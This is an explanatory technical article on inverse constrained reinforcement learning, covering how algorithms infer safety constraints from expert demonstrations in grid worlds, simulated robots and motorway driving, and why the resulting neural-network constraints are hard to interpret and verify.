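# Why constraints learned by inverse constrained reinforcement learning are hard to interpret and verify

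## What is a learned constraint function, and what would it mean to verify one?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer rules from behaviour. An expert, either a person or another program, carries out a task while following a rule that nobody has written down. The algorithm uses recordings of the expert's behaviour and a score for success at the task to learn a function that assigns a cost to each action in each situation. A high cost means the algorithm has classed the action as forbidden in that situation. Engineers can then train a robot or a driving system to do the task well while keeping the total cost low. In most current work the function is a neural network, and it is hard to tell which rule the network has learned or whether it is the right one.

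### Rewards, costs and budgets

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. For example, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated motorway built from recordings of German traffic. At each step the agent receives a *state*, a description of the situation, which here is 76 numbers that include the car's speed and its distances to nearby vehicles. The agent then outputs an *action*, here two numbers that control the car. The *reward* is the score for one step, and the designers choose it so that a car that reaches its destination scores well. The agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, which gives a probability to every possible action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run from start to finish.

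A reward for reaching a destination rarely covers everything that matters on the way. When Liu and colleagues trained an agent on reward alone, it tended to break their intended limits on speed and distance because doing so earned more reward. An agent trained with both limits built in gave up some reward to stay within them.

The usual way of building in such limits is the constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history.) Apart from a term that favours randomness in the policy, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

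$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le \epsilon$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. Training varies the policy $\pi$. Each step has a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, where $c$ is the constraint function. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs, which differ because starting points, other drivers and the policy all involve chance. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less. On the right, $\epsilon$ is the cost budget, the maximum allowed average total cost.

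Suppose $c$ is 1 at every step where the gap to the car in front is under 20 metres and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 to ignore. The total cost of a run is then the number of steps spent too close, and a budget of 5 permits five such steps per run on average. Doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the rule unchanged. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to fix the budget in advance and learn only the function. For the same reason, a constraint function does not define a rule without a budget, and a cost of 0.4 in some state cannot be judged high or low on its own.

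### Hard and soft constraints

Gaurav and colleagues use the example "do not use more than 3 units of energy". As a hard constraint, this means that no single run may use more than 3 units. As a soft constraint, it limits only the average across runs. If an agent uses 2 units in each of nine runs and 12 in a tenth, its average is exactly 3, so it satisfies the soft constraint even though the tenth run used four times what the hard constraint allows.

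If costs are never negative, a budget of zero gives a hard constraint. Any chance of incurring a cost would push the average above zero, so every state-action pair with a non-zero cost is forbidden. A positive budget gives a soft constraint. The hard version of the energy rule would require the state to include the energy used so far, since $c$ depends only on the present state and action. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a different convention for hard constraints. It requires that $c(s_t,a_t)\le 0$ hold with probability 1 at every step, so zero is the boundary between permitted and forbidden values of $c$.

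Whether a hard or soft constraint fits better depends on the rule and the environment. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it more natural to express "do not hit pedestrians" as a hard constraint than as a deduction from the reward. Gaurav and colleagues reply, in effect, that designers can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero in stochastic environments, and that soft constraints also allow for sensor noise and expert mistakes.

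In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) consider only hard constraints because, they argue, safety rules and physical laws are often of that kind. But their network outputs values strictly between 0 and 1, so every state-action pair has a positive cost and no policy could meet a budget of zero. They therefore train the agent with a very small positive budget, which is formally a soft constraint.

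A single bad run shows that an agent breaks a hard constraint, but showing that it breaks a soft one takes enough runs to estimate an average. An agent that satisfies a soft constraint can still cause a rare disaster, because the constraint limits only the average.

### Inferring the rule from an expert

Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning assumes that someone has written down $c$, but often nobody can. Liu and colleagues observe in the benchmark paper that human drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap that vary with traffic, weather and social norms. In the survey's example of merging onto a motorway, a gap that is fine in slow, dense traffic on a clear day is too small at high speed in bad weather. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, mention an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that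 would flip it over, a rule that is easy to state but hard to write as a formula over sensor readings. Skilled drivers can still follow such rules. Anwar and colleagues split a designer's wishes into "do this" and "do not do that", and argue that the first part is usually easy to write as a simple reward. ICRL is meant to learn the second part from demonstrations.

Anwar and colleagues define the problem as follows. The algorithm receives a set of expert trajectories, a budget, and the decision problem with its reward but without its cost function. It has to find a cost function under which the best policy generates the same trajectories as the expert's. This condition applies only to behaviour, so the learned function need not equal the one the expert obeyed.

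Their illustration is a cartoon with two bridges. An agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and the lower bridge is the quicker route. In the real world there is a lion on the lower bridge, but the simulator where engineers train the agent has no lion. An agent trained on the reward alone takes the lower bridge and gets eaten once it leaves the simulator. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge, even though this earns less reward. From this detour the algorithm infers that agents should avoid the lower bridge, and an agent trained with the resulting cost also takes the upper one.

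The learned function marks the lower bridge as costly but contains nothing about the lion, which is the reason to avoid that bridge. If the lion moved to the upper bridge, an agent that relied on the function would walk into it.

The inference also depends heavily on the known reward. The expert's route counts as a detour only because the algorithm has a reward under which the lower bridge is better. Without that reward, the algorithm could not rule out that the expert simply prefers to cross upstream. Gaurav and colleagues assume a known reward because it is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward, or both. The assumption is still common but contested. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists it as one of two restrictive assumptions in existing work; the other is that all demonstrations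 come from a single type of expert. Even with a known reward, different constraints can fit the same demonstrations equally well.

A learned constraint can keep an agent out of a state in a new environment where a learned penalty, subtracted from the reward, would not. The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates this with a small example, given here with numbers added. One route earns 10, another earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. A penalty of 1.5 on some state along the first route explains this choice, because it lowers that route's total to 8.5. A constraint that rules the state out explains it too. In a new environment, the second route earns only 8. The agent with the penalty now takes the first route, 8.5 to 8, and drives through the state that the expert always avoided, while the agent with the constraint still stays out. People hope to gain this rigidity from constraints,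 but it applies to mistakes as well. A state that the algorithm has wrongly ruled out, or wrongly left open, stays that way in the new environment whatever the rewards there.

### What "verified" can refer to

Suppose a company trains a driving system this way and announces that it has verified the learned constraint. It could have made any of three comparisons, and a good result in one does not guarantee good results in the others.

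Verifying a learned constraint may mean comparing it with the true constraint, the rule the expert obeyed. Qadri and colleagues consider an expert who drives a car through a forest without hitting a tree, where the true constraint encodes the trees' locations. They ask whether the learned function is the same as the true constraint and find that often it is not. This comparison requires knowing the true constraint, which nobody does for real drivers. Liu and colleagues therefore set their own rules in the motorway simulator (a speed of at most 40 metres per second, a gap of at least 20 metres) and train an artificial expert to obey them when producing the demonstrations. Gaurav and colleagues also set their own rules, in grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, and report the mean squared error between the true constraint and the recovered one.

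Or the company may have trained an agent on the inferred constraint and checked the agent's behaviour against the true one. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues does this, scoring a recovered constraint by how often the resulting agent breaks the planted rule and how much reward it collects before any violation. Reward is included because an agent could otherwise score well by doing nothing, like a car that avoids speeding by staying parked. Such a score does not directly measure the constraint itself. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why in the parallel case of learned rewards. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent behaves faultlessly while it can reach A, but if A is blocked, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. A bad score can also mislead. *Understanding Learned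 Reward Functions* (2020) points out that when a trained agent fails, it is often unclear whether the learned function was wrong or the agent was trained badly.

Gaurav and colleagues' results show that two methods can match an expert's behaviour about equally well while one recovers the constraint much more accurately. In one of their 7-by-7 grid worlds, their own method and a baseline adapted from imitation learning had behavioural dissimilarity scores of 1.26 and 1.29 (lower is closer to the expert). The mean squared error of the constraint was 0.04 for their method and 0.25 for the baseline. These are averages over five training runs. The 1.26 varied a good deal from run to run, so the behaviour scores are only roughly equal, but the sixfold difference in constraint error was stable.

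Both comparisons use the expert's rule as the standard, but it may not be the rule that people want. If experienced drivers habitually leave 12 metres where the road authority wants 20, then 12 metres is the true constraint and 20 the intended one, and an algorithm that recovers 12 is correct by this standard. Gaurav and colleagues expect that their method, given sub-optimal demonstrations, would find some alternative constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal. In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested something close to this on simulated robots. They mixed random actions into the expert's behaviour so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations broke the planted rule, which here stands for the intended constraint. The trained agents broke the rule significantly more often as that share grew. Random slips are probably an easy case, since real drivers deviate in consistent ways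 that an algorithm could learn as the rule. Zhang and colleagues' formulation, from October 2026, still assumes demonstrations that obey the constraint and are optimal.

Systems engineering distinguishes verification from validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as justifying that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?") and validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society ("did I build the right system?"). That paper concerns general-purpose AI, explicitly excludes self-driving cars, and warns that other authors define the terms differently, but the distinction is useful here. Comparing the true constraint with the intended one is a question of validation. What counts as verification depends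 on the specification. If the specification is the inferred constraint, then showing that the agent stays within its cost budget counts as verification, even though the inferred constraint could be wrong.

There are broadly two ways to gather evidence, and they support different comparisons. One is inspection, which means examining the function itself. If a person could read a rule such as "keep 12 metres away" from the network, they could compare it with the true rule where someone has specified one. Where the true rule is unknown, as on a real road, they could compare it with the intended rule. Inspection does not show whether training has produced an agent that obeys the learned constraint.

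Testing means running the agent and watching for violations. It catches failures of training and works even if nobody can interpret the function. But it covers only the situations that come up in the test, and the tester needs a rule for what counts as a violation. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* similarly points out that people learn rewards when they cannot specify the ground truth by hand, so measuring distance from the ground truth is of little help in the real world. The difficulty is perhaps a little milder with constraints, because a tester can count collisions and overturned vehicles without a formula for the margin that good drivers keep to avoid them. It is harder to test whether the agent keeps that margin too, because nobody has written it down.

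## How does an algorithm turn state-action pairs into a constraint?

As in the example of the two bridges, an algorithm infers a prohibition by comparing what the expert did with what an agent would have done if it had followed only the known reward. The main algorithms all make this comparison, but an early one outputs the inferred prohibitions as a list, while later ones represent them with a neural network.

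### A list of forbidden items

Scobee and Sastry, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work in small worlds with finitely many states and actions, such as the cells of a grid and the moves between them. They borrow the maximum entropy model of behaviour, which Ziebart and colleagues had proposed in 2008 for learning rewards. The model treats the expert as a noisy planner who may take any permitted trajectory but is exponentially more likely to take a better one:

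$$P(\tau\mid C)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)} & \text{if } \tau \text{ contains no pair in } C\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the set of forbidden state-action pairs and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all the trajectories that $C$ permits, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ describes how strongly the expert favors trajectories with high reward. At $\beta=0$ the expert picks a permitted trajectory uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert becomes more likely to pick the one with the highest reward.

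Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a short route with a total reward of −4 or a long one with −6, and let $\beta=1$. Without constraints, the long route has probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6})$, or about 0.12, so ten independent demonstrations that all take it have a likelihood of about $6\times10^{-10}$. If a constraint forbids a cell found only on the short route, the long route has probability 1, and the likelihood of the ten demonstrations rises to 1, more than a billion times its earlier value.

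That factor depends on $\beta$. A careless expert with $\beta=0.1$ would take the long route about 45 per cent of the time even without the constraint, so the same ten demonstrations would favour the constraint by a factor of only about 3,000. The strength of the evidence therefore depends partly on an assumption about how carefully the expert plans.

Scobee and Sastry look for the set $C$ that makes the demonstrations most likely. If all constraint sets are equally plausible beforehand, this is also the most probable set given the data. The rewards and the demonstrations are fixed, so a new constraint can raise the likelihood only by shrinking $Z(C)$. The method therefore forbids trajectories that a noisy planner would probably have taken but that don't appear in the demonstrations.

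An algorithm that only maximizes likelihood will eventually forbid every state-action pair that is absent from the demonstrations. Suppose the example also had a third route, a detour with a reward of −10. Once the short route is forbidden, the long one has probability 0.98, and ten demonstrations of it have a likelihood of 0.83. Forbidding the detour as well raises this likelihood to 1, even though the detour may be legal and the expert may simply have had no reason to take it.

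To avoid this result, Scobee and Sastry build the set up one item at a time. An item is a single state, a single action or a single feature, meaning a labelled property such as "this cell is green". Comparing all combinations would be hopeless, since a 9-by-9 grid already has about $2.4\times10^{24}$ possible sets of forbidden cells. Their algorithm instead repeats four steps:

1. Work out how a noisy planner would behave under the constraints found so far.
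2. For each candidate item, compute the share of that planner's trajectories that would touch it at any point.
3. Set aside every candidate that appears in a demonstration, and pick the one with the largest share from the rest.
4. Add it to the list if it improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than a threshold. Otherwise stop.

A greedy search of this kind can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the list it produces always removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best list of the same length.

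The algorithm measures fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the three-route example, the divergence is 2.13 with nothing forbidden, 0.018 once the short route is closed, and 0 once the detour is closed too. At a threshold of 0.1, the value used in the paper's experiments, the algorithm closes the short route but leaves the detour open. A threshold on likelihood would work less well because likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations. With a hundred demonstrations instead of ten, closing the detour would raise the likelihood from 0.16 to 1, even though the extra ninety repeat the first ten.

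The output is a list that a person can read. In one test, Scobee and Sastry built rules into a 9-by-9 grid and drew a hundred demonstrations from it. The algorithm returned a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and some forbidden cells, all consistent with the true rules. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so an agent would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, and its absence from the demonstrations was not evidence of a ban. Anyone who has the true rules can find this gap by comparing them with the algorithm's list.

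In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that Scobee and Sastry had divided into cells one foot square. The algorithm marked several of the obstacle's cells, along with three where there was no obstacle. It missed the obstacle's other cells because those it had already marked made a walk through the rest unlikely. Lowering the threshold would have added the missing cells, but at the risk of marking more cells with no obstacle. Greedy lists are still used on small grids. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* applies one to a 6-by-6 grid with patches of water that no agent may enter. The resulting picture shows marks on the water and also on ordinary tiles that none of the experts visited.

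The method has two limitations that matter outside such grids. The formula is exact only when each action has one certain outcome, and the algorithm can find a rule only if every demonstration obeys it. If an eleventh demonstration in the two-route example took the short route, any constraint set that forbade this route would give the data a probability of zero, so the algorithm would leave the route open no matter how many experts had avoided it.

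### Replacing the list with a classifier

Anwar and colleagues wanted to apply the same principle to simulated robots, whose positions, speeds and joint forces vary continuously. The greedy search doesn't work there because it ranks each candidate by the share of trajectories that touch it. In a continuous space, a trajectory almost never passes through any given point exactly, so each point has a share of zero and forbidding it changes nothing. The search also requires the transition probabilities (the chances of moving from each state to each other state), which may not be available explicitly even when a simulator can generate runs.

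In place of the list they use a classifier $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, a neural network with weights $\theta$ that gives each state-action pair a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means permitted and a score near 0 means forbidden, so the cost of a pair is $1-\zeta_\theta(s,a)$. The score of a whole trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product of the scores of its pairs. This product takes the place of the yes-or-no test in the maximum entropy formula, and the average log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations becomes

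$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\beta r(\tau_i)+\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\Big]-\log\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. The sum is larger when the expert's trajectories have high scores. The integral plays the part of $Z(C)$, and it shrinks when trajectories with high rewards have low scores.

A score can fall gradually, whereas an item is either on a list or not. In the two-route example, keep the score of the long route at 1 and lower that of the short one:

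| Score of the short route | Agent's chance of taking it | Log-likelihood per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | −2.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | −0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Each reduction makes the demonstrations a little more likely. This gives training a slope to follow, and the network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that raises $\mathcal{L}$ fastest. That direction is the gradient. With $g(\tau)$ short for $\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, the direction that raises the log-score of a single trajectory fastest, it is

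$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}g(\tau_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[g(\tau)\big]$$

The reward in the sum has dropped out because it does not depend on $\theta$. Differentiating the logarithm of the integral gives an average over all trajectories, each weighted by $e^{\beta r(\tau)}\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ divided by the integral. This weight is the probability that a noisy planner $\pi_\theta$, acting under the current constraint, would take the trajectory. An algorithm can therefore estimate the average without computing the integral, by training an agent under the current constraint and averaging over some of its runs.

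The gradient is thus the difference between an average over the expert's trajectories and an average over the agent's. It pushes scores up along the expert's trajectories and down along the agent's. In the example, the downward push on the logarithm of the short route's score equals the agent's probability of taking that route, shown in the middle column of the table. It starts at 0.88 and shrinks as the agent stops taking the route. Once the two averages are equal, the weights stop changing, even if the scores don't match the rule the expert obeyed.

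When the expert and the agent visit the same states, the two pushes oppose each other. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, this overlap slows training and can lead the network to misclassify safe states.

A flexible network can also overfit, much as the likelihood in the three-route example favoured closing a harmless detour. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, a term that makes low scores expensive:

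$$R(\theta)=-\delta\sum_{\tau}\big|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big|$$

The sum runs over the expert's trajectories and the agent's, and $\delta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 (0.5 or 0.6 in the experiments). A low score now has to improve the likelihood by enough to outweigh this penalty, so the regulariser plays roughly the same role as the threshold in the greedy search. However, it acts only along recorded trajectories, so it discourages prohibitions where the expert or the agent goes but has no direct effect on the rest of the space.

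Computing the gradient requires runs from an agent that obeys the current constraint, which keeps changing, so training alternates between the agent and the classifier. Anwar and colleagues start from random weights and train an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost within a very small limit. A penalty on cost rises while the agent exceeds this limit. They then record the agent's runs, update the classifier, and train the agent again under the new scores.

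Liu and colleagues illustrate the alternation with a grid in which the expert takes a roundabout path to a goal. In the first round, the agent goes straight to the goal, and the algorithm marks a region on that path that the expert never entered. In the second, the agent takes the next best path, which also differs from the expert's, and the algorithm marks a region there too. The rounds continue until the agent's path matches the expert's. The marked area therefore depends on which shortcuts the agent tried.

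Training a new agent for every small change to the classifier would take too long, so Anwar and colleagues update the classifier up to ten times using runs from the same agent. These runs become out of date as the scores change, so they reweight the state-action pairs in them. If a pair's score has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4 since the agent was last trained, that pair counts half as much. This correction is an approximation that holds only for small changes, so they stop updating once the behaviour implied by the new constraint differs too much from that implied by the old one.

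The implementation also departs from the derivation by training the agents, in effect, as perfect optimisers, the limiting case in which $\beta$ is infinite. The derivation assumes a noisy planner, and the agent's training objective includes a bonus for randomness meant to produce one, but the published settings set this bonus to zero in every experiment. This weakens the justification that the likelihood is supposed to provide for the learned constraints, though it does not make them wrong.

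### Learning a limit on the average

Both methods so far aim at hard constraints. Gaurav and colleagues want to recover a soft one, with cost function $c$ and budget $\epsilon$. They drop the maximum entropy model and keep a growing collection $\Pi$ of every policy that the algorithm has trained. Write $J^{\pi}(c)$ for the average total cost of policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. Each round first trains the policy that earns the most reward within the budget under the current $c$, and adds it to $\Pi$. It then adjusts the cost function by solving

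$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ J^{\pi}(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^{\pi_E}(c)\le\epsilon$$

The inner minimum selects the past policy that currently has the lowest cost. The outer maximum raises that cost as far as possible, while the condition on the right keeps the expert's cost within the budget. If even the lowest-cost past policy exceeds the budget, all of them do, and the next round has to find a new policy.

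Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert's. The expert is always within budget, so each trained policy earns at least as much reward as the expert does. If the latest policy still differs from the expert's and every policy in $\Pi$ earns strictly more than the expert, then the reward itself, rescaled so that the expert's total equals $\epsilon$, is a cost function that puts all of them over budget. For example, if the expert earns 4, another policy earns 6 and the budget is 1, dividing the reward by 4 gives the expert a cost of 1 and the other policy a cost of 1.5. The procedure therefore cannot settle on a policy other than the expert's, and because there are only finitely many policies, it must eventually reach the expert's.

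The cost function in this proof amounts to the rule "do not earn more than the expert". It would work whatever rule the expert was really following. The algorithm may learn a different cost function, but the theorem does not rule this one out, so the guarantee covers the agent's behaviour but not which constraint the algorithm learns.

The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative, that the number of policies is finite, and that no other policy earns exactly what the expert earns. The first assumption is harmless because it can be met by adding a constant to every reward, and the second holds on any computer because computers store numbers with finite precision. The third is more demanding. Gaurav (2025) restates the theorem in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* without listing this third assumption, but the proof still depends on it, because two different routes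 with equal rewards would have equal costs under the rescaled reward and the proof would not distinguish them.

The version that Gaurav and colleagues implement gives up the guarantee. Because the max-min problem is hard to solve and the collection of policies can become very large, they replace the lowest-cost past policy with a weighted mixture of all past policies and raise the mixture's average cost. This average can rise while one policy's cost stays low. If two past policies each have a cost of 0.9 against a budget of 1, raising one of them to 3 lifts the unweighted average to 1.95 but leaves the other within budget. Gaurav and colleagues report that raising the average usually raises the cost of all the policies, and that the algorithm still converged in their experiments.

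For the adjustment itself they minimise

$$-J^{\text{mix}}(c)+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\ J^{\pi_E}(c)-\epsilon\big)$$

where $J^{\text{mix}}(c)$ is the average cost of the mixture. As long as the expert is within budget, the second term is zero and training simply makes the agents' behaviour more expensive. When the expert goes over, the second term pulls the cost of the expert's behaviour back down, with a strength $\lambda$ that they set to 15 after finding 1.5 too weak. A more common technique, which adjusts $\lambda$ during training, made the cost function oscillate.

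Overlap between expert and agent behaviour is a problem here too, because training then tries to both raise and lower the cost of the same state-action pairs. Gaurav and colleagues reduce this conflict with a second network that estimates how common each pair is in the demonstrations. They give more weight in the mixture to policies and trajectories with many rare pairs, and little or none to those that resemble the expert's. The weighting brought only a minor improvement, and it concentrates the cost on behaviour unlike the expert's, which is not always forbidden.

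### What the change cost in inspection

A greedy algorithm produces a list in which each entry forbids a cell, an action or a feature, and anything not on the list is permitted. The reason for each entry is the share of likely trajectories it removes and how much it improves the fit. A person who thinks an entry is wrong can delete it without changing the others.

A neural network uses the same weights to score all state-action pairs, so changing them to correct one score usually shifts many others. The network also scores pairs that neither the expert nor any agent has visited, and these scores are a by-product of fitting it to other pairs.

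Someone must also decide which scores count as forbidden. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) train a network towards −1 on states that the expert visits and towards 1 on states that the agent visits. They treat every state that scores above a cut-off as unsafe. They choose the cut-off by hand for each task (0.6 for a simulated quadrotor, 0.4 for a simple car and 0.3 for an inverted pendulum), so a score of 0.5 counts as safe for the quadrotor but unsafe for the car.

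Part of the loss comes from the size of the space rather than from the network. On the 7-by-7 grids of Gaurav and colleagues, anyone can compute the score of all 49 cells and draw the result, which is nearly as good as a list. A continuous space could be cut into cells to keep a list, but the number of cells quickly becomes too large. One of the robots in the experiments of Anwar and colleagues has 24 state and action dimensions, and ten intervals for each would give $10^{24}$ cells. Nobody could read a list that long, and there would not be enough data to fill it in, since the demonstrations for this robot were ten runs of 1,000 steps, which touch at most 10,000 cells. Any usable method therefore has to generalise from the pairs in the data to their neighbours. Unlike a list of separate cells, a network does this automatically.

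A formula with a few unknown numbers would also generalise, and it would stay readable. If engineers know that the rule has the form "keep at least $d$ metres away from this point", the algorithm only has to find $d$. For constraints of known form, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for the parameter values under which the demonstrations come closest to being optimal. When the form is unknown, they too use a neural network. They have a new way to obtain examples of forbidden behaviour, using a learned model of the robot's motion to generate higher-reward alternatives close to the demonstrations, so no agent has to try them out. But the learned constraint is still a function that scores states and actions, with no formula to read.

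Gaurav acknowledges in the 2025 thesis that the method can learn constraints over many inputs, but that these constraints are not easy to visualise or interpret. Gaurav therefore holds some inputs fixed and plots the score against the others.

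## Why can a person not read the rule off the trained network?

Plots like Gaurav's work well for a network with three or four inputs, but many tasks for which researchers adopted neural networks involve far more inputs.

### More inputs than anyone can plot

The Ant, a four-legged simulated robot in the experiments of Anwar and colleagues, has 113 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions. Plotting every pair of these 121 variables would take 121 × 120 / 2 = 7,260 plots. Each plot has to hold the other 119 variables fixed, and it could look different if they were fixed at other values. Trying just two values for each of the 119 would produce about $7\times10^{35}$ versions of every plot. The motorway task in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues is smaller, with 76 observed features and 2 action dimensions, but it would still need 3,003 plots with 76 fixed variables in each.

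The planted rule in the Ant task is just that the robot's x-coordinate must not fall below −3. If the network had learned exactly this, every plot with x on one axis would have a straight edge at −3, and every other plot would be a single shade. One plot that breaks this pattern is enough to show that the network has learned something else, but even a full set that fits it is weak evidence that the network has learned the rule. Suppose the network also forbids positions between −3 and 0 when the robot is both tilted and moving fast. If the plots hold the inputs they don't vary at a level body, a low speed and a position ahead of 0, all 7,260 of them will look right.

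Reading the weights is no easier. The Ant's constraint network has two hidden layers of 40 units, so with all 121 inputs it has 6,561 adjustable numbers. Each number gives only the strength of one connection or the offset of one unit, and every unit in the first layer mixes all 121 inputs. Networks of roughly this size can represent a clear rule. When Gaurav and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 64 units directly on their planted rules, without any demonstrations, the error rounded to zero in every task. But training on demonstrations only trains the network to separate the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and a complicated function can do that as well as a simple one.

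Some rules also depend on more variables than one plot can show. In the merging example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, the acceptable gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. Even if a network had learned this rule perfectly, a reader would need a separate plot of gap against speed for every combination of traffic and weather.

### Scores without a fixed boundary

A hand-picked cut-off, like those of Yang and Sibai, can change the rule considerably. Suppose the learned cost of a gap of $g$ metres is

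$$c(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(g-20)/5}}$$

A cut-off of 0.5 turns this into a minimum gap of 20 metres, while a cut-off of 0.3 gives 24 metres and a cut-off of 0.7 gives 16. If the 5 in the formula were 0.5, all three gaps would be within half a metre of 20, so the choice of cut-off matters much less when the score changes sharply. Gaurav and colleagues report that their own method produced sharp functions and that a baseline adapted from imitation learning produced more diffuse ones.

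A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous because it can mean either that there is good evidence that the pair is a borderline case or that there is hardly any evidence at all. The benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues proposes a method that separates the two. For each state-action pair, the network outputs two numbers that define a Beta distribution, a spread of possible scores between 0 and 1. The outputs (2, 2) and (50, 50) both give an average score of 0.5, but the first distribution is wide and the second is narrow. The width indicates how uncertain the score is, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

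A person who checks the network's scores one step at a time can also miss a prohibition, because the method of Anwar and colleagues multiplies the scores along a trajectory. If each of 500 steps has a permission score of 0.99, every step looks harmless, but the whole trajectory scores about 0.007, which means it is almost completely forbidden.

The cost of a single state-action pair means even less under a soft constraint, which limits only the average total cost per run. With a budget of 5, a pair that costs 20 adds only 2 to the average if the agent reaches it once in every ten runs. A cost of 0.1 at each of 100 steps adds 10 and breaks the budget. On a map of costs, the pair that costs 20 would look forbidden and those that cost 0.1 would look harmless.

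The grid worlds of Gaurav and colleagues show how much the reading of such a map depends on the budget. They normally set it to 0.99, so an agent can enter a cell of cost 1 in some runs but not in all of them. They also tried budgets of 2.99 and 5.99, the larger of which lets an agent enter five such cells per run. As the budget grew, more cells received high costs. The network could not offset a sixfold budget by multiplying every cost by six, because its outputs cannot exceed 1. In their pole-balancing tasks, a run can start inside the costly region, and the budget is 30 or 50 to give the cart time to leave, so a high cost there means that the cart should not stay, rather than that it must never be there.

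### What the published plots show

Gaurav and colleagues also learned a constraint from about 100 recorded drives on a German motorway, and their plots are unusually easy to read. The horizontal axis is the car's speed, and the vertical axis is the centre-to-centre distance to the vehicle in front. Light areas have a high cost, dark areas have a low one, and red dots mark the combinations the human drivers visited. The required distance grows with speed, from roughly 60 to 80 metres at 20 metres per second to between 125 and 150 metres near 40 metres per second. At both speeds, this is a time gap of about three to four seconds.

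A reader can spot some errors in these plots at a glance. Two baseline methods assign a high cost to some very large distances, which makes no sense as a safety rule. More of the drivers' red dots also fall in these methods' high-cost areas. But nobody knows the true rule on this road, so a reader cannot tell from the plot whether three to four seconds is a limit the drivers respected or just the gap they happened to keep.

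The plot is clear because the constraint network had only two inputs. The car's state in this task has 14 features, including acceleration and steering angle, but Gaurav and colleagues gave the constraint network only speed and distance. The plot therefore shows the whole function rather than a slice of it. But by choosing the inputs, they also decided in advance which quantities the rule could involve. If drivers kept a longer distance whenever the car ahead was braking, the network could not represent that, and the plot would not show that anything was missing.

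Each plot is also an average over five training runs that started from different random numbers. Suppose the five networks had sharp boundaries at 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 metres. Their average would fall gradually between 60 and 80 metres, and a reader might conclude that the rule was vague around 70. An engineer who installed one of the five would get a sharp rule with a boundary up to 10 metres from 70. Averaging is reasonable for reporting how a method performs, but an engineer inspecting a constraint before using it needs a plot of the particular network that will control the car.

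The shading can also mislead. A cost of 0.01 looks black on a scale from 0 to 1, but if it is incurred at every step of a long run in the motorway task, where the discount factor is 0.99, it adds up to about 1, ten times the budget of 0.1. By contrast, a single step at the maximum cost fits within the budget if it comes more than about 230 steps into the run and the other steps cost nothing, because discounting has by then reduced its weight to less than 0.1.

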